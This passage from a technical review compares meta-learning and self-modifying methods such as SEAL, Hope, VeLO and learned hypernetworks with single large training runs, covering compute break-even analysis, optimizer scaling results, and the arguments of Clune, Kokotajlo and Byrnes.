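Peng and colleagues fixed this by limiting the learning rate according to how much of the old memory the network keeps and how far the key and value differ. In the example, the limit cuts β from 0.5 to 0.025, which lowers the factor to 0.975. They proved that their controls prevent updates from ever enlarging the memories. VisionHOPE then achieved competitive results on standard tests of image classification, object detection and image segmentation.

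Keeping the network stable limits how much it can modify itself. A network that keeps 95% of its memory at each step can write at most about 5% of self-generated change, however high a learning rate its memory generates. Hope may be less prone to this problem, since its memories are small networks instead of matrices and it trained successfully at 1.3 billion weights. But in VisionHOPE, another group's test of the self-modifying rule, the rule worked only after people had limited it.

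The public evidence also comes from models far below frontier scale. The largest Hope model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion weights, and the adapted Llama with 8 billion lacks the self-modifying part. Models such as NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron already use linear attention, the simplest relative of these self-modifying layers.

### Networks that control their learning or their offspring

Other researchers have tried self-modification without gradient descent in the inner loop. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, use a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together:

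P ← λ · P + η · m · (activity of receiving unit) · (activity of sending unit)

P is a changeable part of the weight, λ makes it fade, and m turns learning up, down or off. A small control network computes m from the main network's activity and from whether its last answer was correct. The outer loop trains everything else, including the control network, and these weights then stay fixed. The changeable parts reset to zero at the start of each episode.

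In one task, the network has to work out the hidden order of eight items. It sees pairs of neighbors, such as A and B or B and C, and learns from feedback which one ranks higher. It then has to compare items it has never seen together, such as B and E. AutoHebb beat other learning models at this and at a similar grouping task, but it did worse without the control network, which decides when to learn. Levine and colleagues also worked out the algorithm their trained networks were using, which nobody has fully done for VeLO or DiscoRL. But each item is a random list of 100 numbers, and there is no evidence yet that the method would work on language.

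The changes that Hope and AutoHebb networks make to themselves are temporary. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes networks whose changes are permanent and heritable. These networks generate weights for other networks. Each one produces a controller for a simulated task, as well as random changes to a copy of itself. The copies that score best become the next parents. Each network also sets the size of the changes to its offspring, so selection acts on both the mutation rate and skill.

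In one test, the networks evolved to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers reversed the controls at generation 600 and switched them back at generation 1,000. The population returned to near-perfect balancing within a few generations. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, the networks learned to make it walk and reduced their own mutation rates once they had found good solutions.

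Here too, part of the system has to stay fixed. To generate all its own weights, a network would need a final layer that outputs more numbers than it contains. Pedersen and colleagues avoid this with a final layer of random weights that never changes, and they also cap the size of each mutation. They describe a 2018 experiment in which self-copying networks built up copying errors until later generations could no longer do their task, and a 2021 design that became stable by copying some of its weights exactly. People still choose the task, the score and the rule for picking parents. The populations in the pole-balancing test had only 30 members.

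## SEAL: a language model trained to write its own fine-tuning data

A Hope model loses what it learns from a text when the text ends. Researchers at MIT built SEAL to make lasting changes to the weights of an existing language model. The model writes its own training material, and an ordinary fine-tuning program trains it on that material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call this material a "self-edit" and compare it to the notes a student makes before an exam. An outer loop trains the model to write more effective self-edits.

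### From one passage to new weights

The main experiment uses SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions about each one. Suppose a passage says that a town's library opened in 1911 in a former flour mill. SEAL handles it in five steps:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B (an open model with 7 billion weights), receives the passage and an instruction to list its implications. It might write "The library building is older than the library."
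2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, going over them ten times.
3. The updated copy answers questions without seeing the passage, such as "What was the library building before 1911?" GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and the share it marks correct is the self-edit's score.
4. The system does this for five different self-edits, with three fine-tuning runs each, and keeps the self-edit with the best average score.
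5. After 50 passages, the outer loop trains the original model to produce the 50 winning self-edits when it sees the matching passages.

The fine-tuning in step 2 uses LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

new W = W + A · B

A is tall and narrow, and B is short and wide. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million entries, while an adapter of the size used here has 256,000.

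The two-level problem is to choose the weights w that maximize the average score of fine-tune(w, e), where e is a self-edit that the model wrote using the same weights w. The outer loop can't backpropagate through the score, so it trains the model to imitate the self-edits that scored well. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, but training was unstable.

After scoring a self-edit, the system discards the updated copy of the model. The outer loop therefore only makes the model better at writing self-edits, without collecting facts about libraries.

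### Absorbing facts from passages

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of the outer loop and tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one test, the model trained on material from each passage separately, starting from the same weights every time. In the other, it trained on material from all 200 passages in a single run. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without the passage.

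| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helps, so the rewriting matters. Training on the model's rewrites raised the score by 7.3 points more with the outer loop than without it. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1's material is too small to mean much, because a score on 974 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The larger lead in the 200-passage test may not hold either. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), a secondary summary that appears to draw on a later revision of the paper, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1.

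Rewording the instruction improved results as much as the outer loop did. The untrained model's self-edits scored 49.3% when it was asked for a "long list" of implications and 49.4% when it was asked to rewrite the passage in several ways. Both beat the 47.0% that SEAL reached with the original instruction after two rounds. The outer loop still added between 2.5 and 11.4 points with every instruction, and the best result was 55.6%, with rewriting. But as with learned optimizers and architecture search, a stronger hand-designed starting point accounts for much of what the outer loop first seemed to add.

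### Abstract puzzles

The other experiment used ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another from a few example pairs. Each self-edit was a list of settings: whether to create extra examples by rotating or resizing the grids, which parts of the text to train on, the learning rate, and the number of passes. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights. Training used 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. The model then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles.

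After outer-loop training, 72.5% of the self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without that training. With in-context learning alone, the model solved none of the puzzles. Settings chosen by people scored 100%, but only because the researchers had picked puzzles that good settings could solve.

This is a large gain on a very small test. The gain also doesn't require the model to adapt its learning to each puzzle, since the human-chosen settings were the same for every puzzle. The outer loop may simply have found one good set of defaults, as a search over learning rates would.

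### Hypernetworks

Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires fine-tuning and testing a model, whereas reinforcement learning for language models usually gets its reward from a single forward pass or a simple comparison of texts. One round of SEAL's outer loop needs 750 fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two H100 GPUs, so two rounds used about 24 GPU-hours. That is practical at this size, but the compute saved later is limited because every new passage still needs its own fine-tuning run. The outer loop also needs passages with questions and answers, which most text lacks.

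Hypernetworks avoid the fine-tuning run by generating an adapter's weights directly. Text-to-LoRA (2025) produces an adapter from a task description. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes it as one small network that takes encodings of the task, the layer and the type of weight matrix, and outputs the adapter for that matrix. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) produces an adapter from a whole document. According to *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), the base model processes the document, and the hypernetwork then turns the model's internal states into the adapter matrices A and B for each layer, all in one forward pass.

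Doc-to-LoRA's meta-training teaches the hypernetwork to imitate a slower process, in which a model learns to answer without the document as it would with the document in its prompt. After meta-training, absorbing a document takes almost no time. With the adapters, the model retrieved a hidden detail almost perfectly from documents up to four times as long as the base model could normally read. But the compute has moved into meta-training, so the question is again whether the system will absorb enough documents to justify it. *SHINE* (2026), a similar system, needs one stage of training on general text and another on questions and answers, much as language models do.

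*Internalizer* (2026) is the largest example so far. It writes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights and is 20 times the size of any earlier target. With nothing in the prompt, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 points more than the base model. This test gives the model the correct text up to each token and is easier than answering questions about the document. Most of the hypernetwork can be reused with a new base model by refitting only its first and last layers, which would spread the compute for meta-training over several generations of models.

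Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Merger* that keeping a separate adapter for each document is unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They got better results by merging the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the documents before it produced an adapter than by merging finished adapters. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights each time a supervisor gives the agent written feedback.

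### What would count as accumulation

Self-editing would accumulate if the model kept the gains from each round and those gains reduced the compute or data needed for the same improvement in later rounds. Both conditions are necessary. A model that kept everything but learned at a constant rate would only store more knowledge, and learning faster would not lead to accumulation if the model kept losing what it learned.

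Researchers could test this by giving a model ten equally difficult batches of new material, retesting it on every earlier batch after each round, and recording how much compute each point of improvement took. Scores on the old batches should hold steady while the compute per point falls. The test also needs a copy of the model that receives no updates, to show whether the edits help.

### Edits applied in sequence

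Early evidence suggests that what the model learns from one self-edit does not survive later ones well. Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for a short series of passages one after another, keeping each change, and accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The model showed this catastrophic forgetting but did not collapse completely.

A longer series of updates did far more damage. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) updated a 7-billion-weight model on 100 passages in a row. They compared SEAL's procedure with their own method, SCoL, in which the model names the layers to change and the outer loop's reward subtracts any loss of accuracy on earlier passages.

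| Method | Accuracy right after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL without the forgetting penalty | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SEAL's procedure left the model unable to answer questions it could answer before any training. SCoL is a big improvement, and the forgetting penalty clearly works. But a fixed choice of layers retains almost as much, so the learned choice mostly helps with new passages. SCoL's final 20.5% is still below the 28.2% of a model with no updates. The compute problem also remains, because meta-training tries ten candidate updates for each passage and has to process the passages in order.

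Replaying old material is more effective. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model six batches of 500 facts. Without replay, the model kept 19.3% of its recall of the first batch after learning the other five. When half of the training material for each later batch came from earlier batches, it kept 84.8%. New learning still fell sharply, from 54.8% of the first batch to 18.5% of the sixth, and the figure for the sixth was almost the same without replay. Training on all 3,000 facts at once gave 61.2% recall, about twice the 31.0% average from the sequence with replay. Replay therefore preserved much of what the model had learned, but later rounds became harder, whereas accumulation would have made them easier.

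Forgetting may still be solvable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model can greatly reduce forgetting by generating its own replay text, if it has enough spare capacity. Most of those experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and a single new task. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a model that sees a demonstration in its prompt to teach a copy of itself that doesn't. According to *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), this method causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Some facts that seem lost are also partly retained. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model can stop giving a learned answer while still assigning it a raised probability.

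Hand-designed editing methods, which change weights directly to insert isolated facts, have handled many more successive edits than SEAL. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) describes one that remained robust through 2 million edits, so a network can take that many small changes without breaking down. But inserting separate facts is a much narrower task than what SEAL attempts, and inserting one fact doesn't make the next easier to insert.

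### Repeating the outer loop

The model might still get better at writing self-edits over successive rounds of SEAL's outer loop, even if it doesn't retain the facts it learns from them. With the original instruction, two rounds raised accuracy from 39.7% to 43.7% and then to 47.0%, and Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after that.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues ran four rounds with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. With the "implications" instruction, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4%. With the stronger "rewrite" instruction, it fell from 50.3% to 40.7%, apparently because the model learned to produce shorter, safer rewrites that left out facts. The setup differed from SEAL's in several ways. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training material and kept fine-tuning settings that Zweiger and colleagues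 had tuned for an older model. Either choice could have caused the decline.

The model also wrote its own instructions and chose its own training settings, which is closer to a model improving how it improves. When it was given a record of the best and worst earlier instructions, its score rose from 4.4% to 45.1% in two rounds, then fell to 36.5%. By the end, the five instructions it proposed in each round were nearly identical. None of its instructions ever displaced the two human-written ones at the top of the record.

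### Larger models and deployed systems

Larger models may be better at self-editing. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's developers, told VentureBeat (*Self improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*) that self-editing improved with model size in the revised paper's experiments. The team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains.

In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited itself without fine-tuning. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the model compared its finished answers to math problems with those that had run out of tokens, found an internal pattern that separated them, and weakened it. Faisal also reports that the gains compounded over successive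 edits, the most encouraging sign of survival so far. But this doesn't show that later edits became easier to find, and a model can gain only once from correcting a habit of running out of tokens.

No major deployed model appears to keep updates that it wrote for itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* still describes the normal practice as training a model once, freezing it and deploying it. The chatbots cited in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) are partial precedents, because they learned from feedback collected during use. Pari expects that updating weights in use will need new systems infrastructure. Adapters could make this easier, because a provider can load a different one for each request, as *Internalizer* proposes. But the base model and the hypernetwork that writes the adapters then stay the same, so absorbing one document doesn't help the system absorb the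 next.

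## When two-level training would compete with one large training run

The table below compares the seven cases, with MAML and in-context learning on separate rows. The compute column covers meta-training only.

| Method | What the outer loop changes | Compute for meta-training | Largest or hardest test of transfer | Strongest rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Update rule and step sizes | 4,000 TPU-months | Language model, 8 billion weights | Tuned hand-designed optimizers | Ahead on small tasks, behind above about 500 million weights |
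| Celo2 with ELO | Direction of each update | 6.4 GPU-hours | Language model, 1.3 billion weights | Muon | Ahead at 30 and 124 million weights, behind at 1.3 billion |
| MAML | Starting weights | Low (small networks and images) | Photos of bird species | Ordinary classifier with a new head | Level or behind on familiar images, well behind on unfamiliar ones |
| In-context learning | All weights, during pretraining | None beyond pretraining | Large language models in general use | Fine-tuning on the same examples | Ahead when examples are few |
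| ASI-ARCH | Network design | 10,000 GPU-hours | Language model, 1.3 billion weights | Mamba2 | Slightly ahead on equal data, but slow to train |
| DiscoRL | Reinforcement learning rule | 61,000 TPU-hours | Unseen games such as NetHack | MuZero | Ahead on Atari, slightly behind on Sokoban |
| Hope | Starting state of self-modifying memories | None beyond pretraining | Language model, 1.3 billion weights | Titans and transformers | Ahead on perplexity, far behind transformers on exact recall |
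| SEAL | How a model writes its own training data | About 24 GPU-hours | 200 new passages | Data written by GPT-4.1 | About level, but later updates erase the gains |

The amount of meta-training explains little of this pattern. VeLO used far more meta-training than Celo2 and did worse on large language models. How much the conditions of meta-training differ from those of use explains much more. Pretraining produces in-context learning and Hope's starting memories in the same model that people later use, so neither has to carry over from a small network to a large one. VeLO, Celo2 and ASI-ARCH learned from small models and lost some or all of their lead on larger ones. DiscoRL's rule, which doesn't act on weights directly, did carry over to larger agents.

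The result also depends on which optimizer the learned one is compared with. At 1.3 billion weights, Celo2 beat tuned AdamW but lost to Muon. A developer will compare a learned method with the best alternative, and people keep improving the alternatives.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that meta-training takes compute M and that one later training run with a hand-designed method takes C. The learned method needs only 1/s as many steps to reach the same result, but each step takes 1 + h times as long. For n later runs, the totals are:

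hand-designed method: n · C

learned method: M + n · C · (1 + h)/s

The learned method uses less compute overall when

n > M / [C · (1 − (1 + h)/s)]

This requires s to be greater than 1 + h. Otherwise the learned method saves nothing on each run, and no number of runs can make up for the meta-training.

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that VeLO's meta-training used about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. If each later run is the size of GPT-3's, M/C is 10, and the break-even number of runs is as follows:

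| Speed-up s | No overhead | 2% overhead | 15% overhead | 30% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| 1.4 | 35 | 37 | 56 | 140 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 138 | Never | Never |
| 1 | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The overheads are realistic. VeLO's developers estimated an overhead of 2% for a model the size of PaLM, and the full version of Celo2 adds 30%. Muon's steps took about 15% longer than AdamW's in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026).

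At VeLO's fourfold speed-up on small tasks, it would therefore take about 13 GPT-3-sized runs to save as much compute as training the optimizer used. At a 1.1-fold speed-up it would take 110 runs, even with no overhead. But VeLO falls behind tuned rivals at sizes far below GPT-3's 175 billion weights, so it would probably never save that much compute on runs of GPT-3's size.

The tenfold estimate may be too high for this purpose. It appears to count what VeLO's chips could have done at full capacity, which no large training run reaches. If a GPT-3 run used 40% of capacity, the same chips could have trained about four GPT-3s in the same time. The break-even points without overhead would then fall to about 5 runs at a fourfold speed-up and 44 at a 1.1-fold speed-up.

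The size of the later runs matters more. For a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute, M/C is 0.1, and a speed-up of just 1.1 would save more compute within two runs than VeLO's meta-training used. Companies that train very large models could easily repeat meta-training on that scale, but VeLO offers no speed-up for runs that large.

For Celo2, even a 1% speed-up without overhead on a single run of 500 GPU-hours would save more than the 4.5 hours spent on meta-training, but it is unclear whether Celo2 is any faster than Muon.

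Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At that ratio, Celo2's lead over Muon at 124 million weights, which was 0.014% of the loss, is worth about 0.3% of the compute. At 1.3 billion weights, even the version of Celo2 improved with ELO was behind Muon.

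### Hidden costs on both sides

The formula omits the compute used to develop the hand-designed method. This is reasonable for a developer who can download the method, but less reasonable for comparing two ways of doing research. Muon also took experiments to develop, and a company deciding whether to fund researchers' experiments or an outer loop should count the compute used in such experiments as part of the hand-designed method's total.

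The formula also omits the compute used for tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models. Picking a setting at random from a fixed list, instead of using the best one, made validation results over the whole run worse by an average of 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. An optimizer that needed no tuning, which was the goal of VeLO's developers, could save several trial runs for each real one. The saving is smaller if developers can tune on small models and use the same settings on large ones.

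The same study shows how much the overhead h can matter. Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both used the same data. With equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language. The standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time, so each step took roughly twice as long as the model's own computation. A speed-up of 1.4 can't offset that much overhead. Better code can reduce the overhead enough, as the 15% figure shows, so a fair test of a learned optimizer needs efficient implementations of both methods.

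### How far small-scale gains have to carry

A developer with a total budget B has to divide it between the outer loop and the final model. If a fraction f pays for N equal inner runs, each inner run gets fB/N and the final run gets (1 − f)B. The final run is then larger than each inner run by a factor of

N · (1 − f) / f

If 1,000 inner runs share a fifth of the compute budget and the final run gets the rest, the final run uses 4,000 times as much compute as each inner run. This ratio doesn't depend on the total budget, so more compute doesn't narrow the gap in scale across which a discovery has to hold up. Using fewer inner runs does narrow it, but gives the outer loop less to learn from.

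In-context learning avoids this trade-off, since every inner run in pretraining trains the full-sized model.

Researchers who design methods by hand face the same problem, since they also test ideas on small models first. The recent record of hand-designed optimizers provides mixed evidence on how well small-scale gains carry over to larger models.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven carefully tuned optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Many earlier papers had claimed that a new optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW. But adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model, so a weak baseline could account for the whole claimed speed-up. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The best ones all treat each weight matrix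 as a unit, as Muon does, and they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with a standard amount of data.

Qiu and colleagues used a similar setup and reached a different conclusion. They set the learning rate by μP, the scaling rules behind the learned optimizer μLO, and reduced weight decay as models got wider. With these rules, Muon and two related optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they scaled Muon's settings the way that suits AdamW, its efficiency at the largest size fell below 1.1 times AdamW's.

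Wrong settings could therefore explain much of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They predicted the best settings for the 1.2-billion-weight models from smaller models, and they describe a full check of those predictions only for AdamW. But Qiu and colleagues left the optimizer's own computation out of their efficiency figures, so the true figure would be somewhat below 1.4.

At a fixed amount of text per weight, compute grows with the square of model size, so the two studies' compute ranges span factors of only about 85 and 54, far short of 4,000. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained models with up to 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active at a time, on a trillion tokens. The largest run used about 25,000 times the compute of the smallest standard run in Wen and colleagues' study. Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW, even with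 twice as much data per step, which usually makes training less efficient. The predicted crossover at 7 billion weights did not appear, although these models had a different design and much larger batches, which favor Muon. On the finished 72-billion-weight model, Muon's average was 4.5 points higher on coding tests but 3.3 points lower on mathematics.

So a component that works better on small models can still work better at a much larger scale. But the NVIDIA team also found a case in which a small test was misleading. SOAP, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, normally updates part of its internal state only every ten steps or so. On a model with 621 million weights, the infrequent updates caused oscillations but training recovered, while on a model with 8 billion weights, training diverged. An outer loop that scored designs by their final loss on the smaller model would have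 had little reason to reject this design. After the researchers fixed the problem, SOAP did slightly better than Muon on a model with 30 billion weights.

Optimizer rankings can change with run length as well as model size. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), the optimizer ADANA starts out behind Muon and catches up as training gets longer, so a search with short inner runs would have ranked it too low. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) criticizes comparisons that fit loss to total compute alone, because total compute combines model size and amount of data into one number.

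These results weigh against training an outer loop only on small models. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, Muon's gain persisted in larger models because people knew from theory how to adjust its settings for model size. An outer loop can't learn such a rule if it never varies model size. People have to either build in the rule, as they did for μLO, or meta-train on models of very different sizes, which takes much more compute.

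### The supply of tasks and the precision of scores

Meta-training also needs many tasks that resemble the eventual use. Pretraining gets them from the variety of web text, and DiscoRL got them from a growing collection of games. GREMLIN had an unlimited supply of random games but did poorly on human-made ones, which showed that quantity alone isn't enough.

Learned optimizers have a different problem, which is that the relevant tasks are large training runs and nobody can afford many of those, although anyone can generate millions of small training tasks, as VeLO did.

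The outer loop also needs scores precise enough to detect an improvement. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* gives Muon's loss at 124 million weights as 3.313, plus or minus 0.008. If 0.008 is the typical variation between repeated runs, it corresponds to about 5% of compute by Qiu and colleagues' rule. A researcher would then need about eight runs of each design to show reliably that one is 5% more efficient, and nearly 200 of each to show a 1% advantage. Starting both designs from the same weights and data, as in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, cancels only some of the noise.

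This helps explain AlphaEvolve's practical success, since Google could confirm a 1% reduction in training time by timing the new code. A change to the learning rule that reduced training time by 1% would be just as valuable but far harder to detect. Outer loops should therefore do best where measurement is exact and takes little compute, as with chip-level code and many games, and worst where the only reliable score is the final quality of a large model.

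### Clune on learned components

Clune argued in 2019 that learned components eventually replace hand-designed ones. His main example was computer vision, where researchers first tried to program systems by hand. They then designed features, such as edge detectors, and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, they had enough data and computation to learn the whole system, and the learned systems worked better. Clune expected the same to happen to learning methods themselves.

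Clune called the resulting program an AI-generating algorithm, and thought that generating learning environments was its hardest and least studied part. Biological evolution shows that such a process can work, though it used an enormous amount of computation. Clune also doubted that people could find dozens of building blocks of intelligence and fit them together by hand. He considered the hand-designed and automated paths roughly equally promising, and said only that the automated one was, on balance, more likely to reach general AI first.

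In-context learning is the best evidence in the table for Clune's view, since nobody designed the procedure by which a language model learns from its prompt. DiscoRL also supports his view, especially his emphasis on environments.

The evidence that automated search finds better architectures than people design has weakened since 2019, when Clune could cite architecture search's records on two standard image benchmarks. Random search later did nearly as well in the same search spaces, and the human-designed transformer became the dominant architecture. Language models also gained a wide range of abilities from a fairly simple design and a single objective, so designing AI by hand has needed far fewer building blocks than Clune feared.

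The comparison with vision also has a weakness. An image classifier learns from millions of labeled images, each of which yields a gradient for every weight in the network, whereas an outer loop often gets one noisy number from an entire training run. Learning replaced hand design in vision when data became plentiful, and the equivalent data for learning algorithms is still scarce. Clune's trend could continue, but the table suggests it will do so first where the outer loop gets rich feedback, as in pretraining.

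### Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase

Much more compute might make up for an inefficient outer loop. Daniel Kokotajlo explored this in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, a thought experiment about what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. A project on the scale of GPT-3 could have used about 10³⁵ operations instead of 10²³.

One of the essay's five proposals, "Crystal Nights", is to repeat evolution. Programmers would build a planet-sized virtual world, fill it with simple creatures, and let them evolve for up to a billion simulated years. Kokotajlo cites forecaster Ajeya Cotra's estimate that this would take about 10⁴¹ operations, a million times the budget. He suggests that starting with large-brained land animals might save a factor of 10 to 100. Programmers could also make big brains easier to maintain, raise the mutation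 rate, prevent wasteful competition, such as for larger antlers, and reward intelligence directly, much as breeders changed dogs faster than nature changed wolves. These measures would have to save another factor of 10,000 to 100,000, but Kokotajlo doesn't estimate how much they would save.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that this world would get transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. That estimate covers all five proposals together, and two of the others start with one enormous model, so it is weak evidence about whether evolution would succeed. In one of those two, training a model with 10¹⁷ weights takes about a tenth of the budget. Much of the rest goes to an outer loop that breeds 50,000 teams of copies of that model for 50,000 generations. The outer loop therefore builds on the large training run instead of competing with it. NVIDIA's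 Puzzle and other searches that reached production also build on large training runs.

Forecasters who ask how much compute a technology would need tend to assume that building it is a sensible use of that compute, but there may be an easier way to get the same result. A comment beneath the essay raises this issue, which is the reason for the single-run baseline.

The table can't show whether an outer loop would work at 10³⁵ operations, since VeLO's meta-training took roughly 10²⁴. It does suggest what the extra compute would change. If a fifth of the compute went to a million inner runs, each would have about 200,000 times GPT-3's compute. A method that only had to work at GPT-3's size would no longer have to carry over to models larger than those in its inner runs, which was where VeLO and Celo2 were weakest. But the remaining compute would be enough for a single run four million times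 larger than each inner run. A trillionfold increase in compute would therefore make outer loops much more powerful in absolute terms but no more competitive with one large model.

### Byrnes on how much an outer loop can design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes doubts that an outer loop would do most of the design work. Byrnes accepts that automated search may well help to build general AI, for example by choosing learning rates or the number of layers, but considers it unlikely that a search will invent the central learning algorithm while its programmers have no idea how the result works.

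The main argument is that the outer loop would get too little information. A system that learns about the world from scratch might need weeks or months for each inner run, perhaps more than a year, so the outer loop would get very few results over a few years of development. Byrnes expects it to have "only dozens of bits of information", which is enough to tune a human design but not to create a new one. By comparison, the ordinary training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, drew on many gigabytes of experience.

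Byrnes also argues that learning works well for image recognition but should work badly for designing learning algorithms. Automated design suits programs that, like image classifiers, are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. A learning algorithm is slow to run and rests on a few simple principles, so people are well placed to design it.

Picking one design out of the 1,773 in ASI-ARCH's search conveys about 11 bits of information. Feedback during the search can add more, but even three useful bits from every experiment would total about 660 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Few of the designs' components were original, which is consistent with the search having supplied little information.

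VeLO and Celo2 avoid the limit by using tiny inner runs, which give the outer loop plenty of information, but only about small networks. The failures of learned optimizers at scale show the weakness of this approach. Byrnes's argument covers the alternative of using large inner runs, from which the outer loop can learn only a little.

DiscoRL is the strongest challenge to Byrnes among the explicit outer loops. Byrnes wrote that, as far as he knew, efforts to learn a whole learning algorithm had not led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since produced such a result. But people designed the framework that surrounds the learned rule, so DiscoRL falls between tuning a human design and inventing a new one.

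In-context learning is a harder case, because pretraining used far more than dozens of bits and produced a learning procedure that researchers still don't fully understand. Byrnes sets GPT-3 aside because its weights stay fixed after training and its context is limited, so in his view it can't keep building on what it learns without further training. If larger models of this kind did lead to general AI, he would expect them to keep updating their weights in use. SEAL is an attempt to add such updates, but it has trouble retaining what it learns. Whether in-context learning counts against Byrnes's argument therefore depends on how much a model can achieve by learning within its context alone.

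The essay also argues that algorithms found by search would run slowly. A search that isn't given a sorting routine might build one out of matrix multiplications, which would run more slowly than ordinary code. Byrnes expects a slowdown of several orders of magnitude. The measured slowdowns for Celo2 and ASI-ARCH's finalists were much smaller, at most about a third. But people had restricted these searches to operations that run well on existing chips, so the results don't show how slow the algorithms from a completely open search would be.

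Language models have also changed the situation since Byrnes wrote the essay, because an agent that proposes designs brings knowledge from thousands of papers, and experiments no longer have to supply all the information. It reads earlier work, forms hypotheses and tests them, which is close to what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach. If AI agents design the next major learning algorithm, Byrnes could be right about the design process even though the designer wasn't human.

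### If text runs out before compute

The break-even formula assumes that a developer could otherwise make good use of the meta-training compute in a larger run. That becomes less true if fresh text runs out before compute does. More compute would then mean training a larger model on the same text or making more passes over it, and both bring diminishing returns. The compute M would have fewer good alternative uses, and the overhead h would matter less. The comparison would depend mainly on how much a method can learn from each token.

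Better optimizers can already reduce the amount of text needed for training. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss, over a wide range of training lengths. Qiu and colleagues found that the most efficient ratio was 9.6 tokens per weight for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon. For the same compute, a model trained with Muon would therefore be somewhat larger and use about 12% less text. AdamW's lead on language in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* came from its faster steps, which would matter little if text rather than time were the limit.

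Two-level training would still compete with other uses of spare compute, such as generating synthetic text, training models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or rewriting text that developers already have. In SEAL, rewriting passages helped considerably even without an outer loop. The fair baseline would be the best of these alternatives, given the same text and compute.

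Today's learned optimizers also handle scarce data poorly. Huang and colleagues found that theirs overfitted on image tasks with the data augmentation that worked best for AdamW, and needed six random changes to each image instead of four. VeLO, whose outer loop rewarded only low training loss, had a similar weakness on ResNet-50. A model can reach a low training loss by memorizing, so if text were scarce, the outer loop would have to score each inner run on held-out text after several passes over the same data.

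## Whether such a shift would make AI capabilities jump

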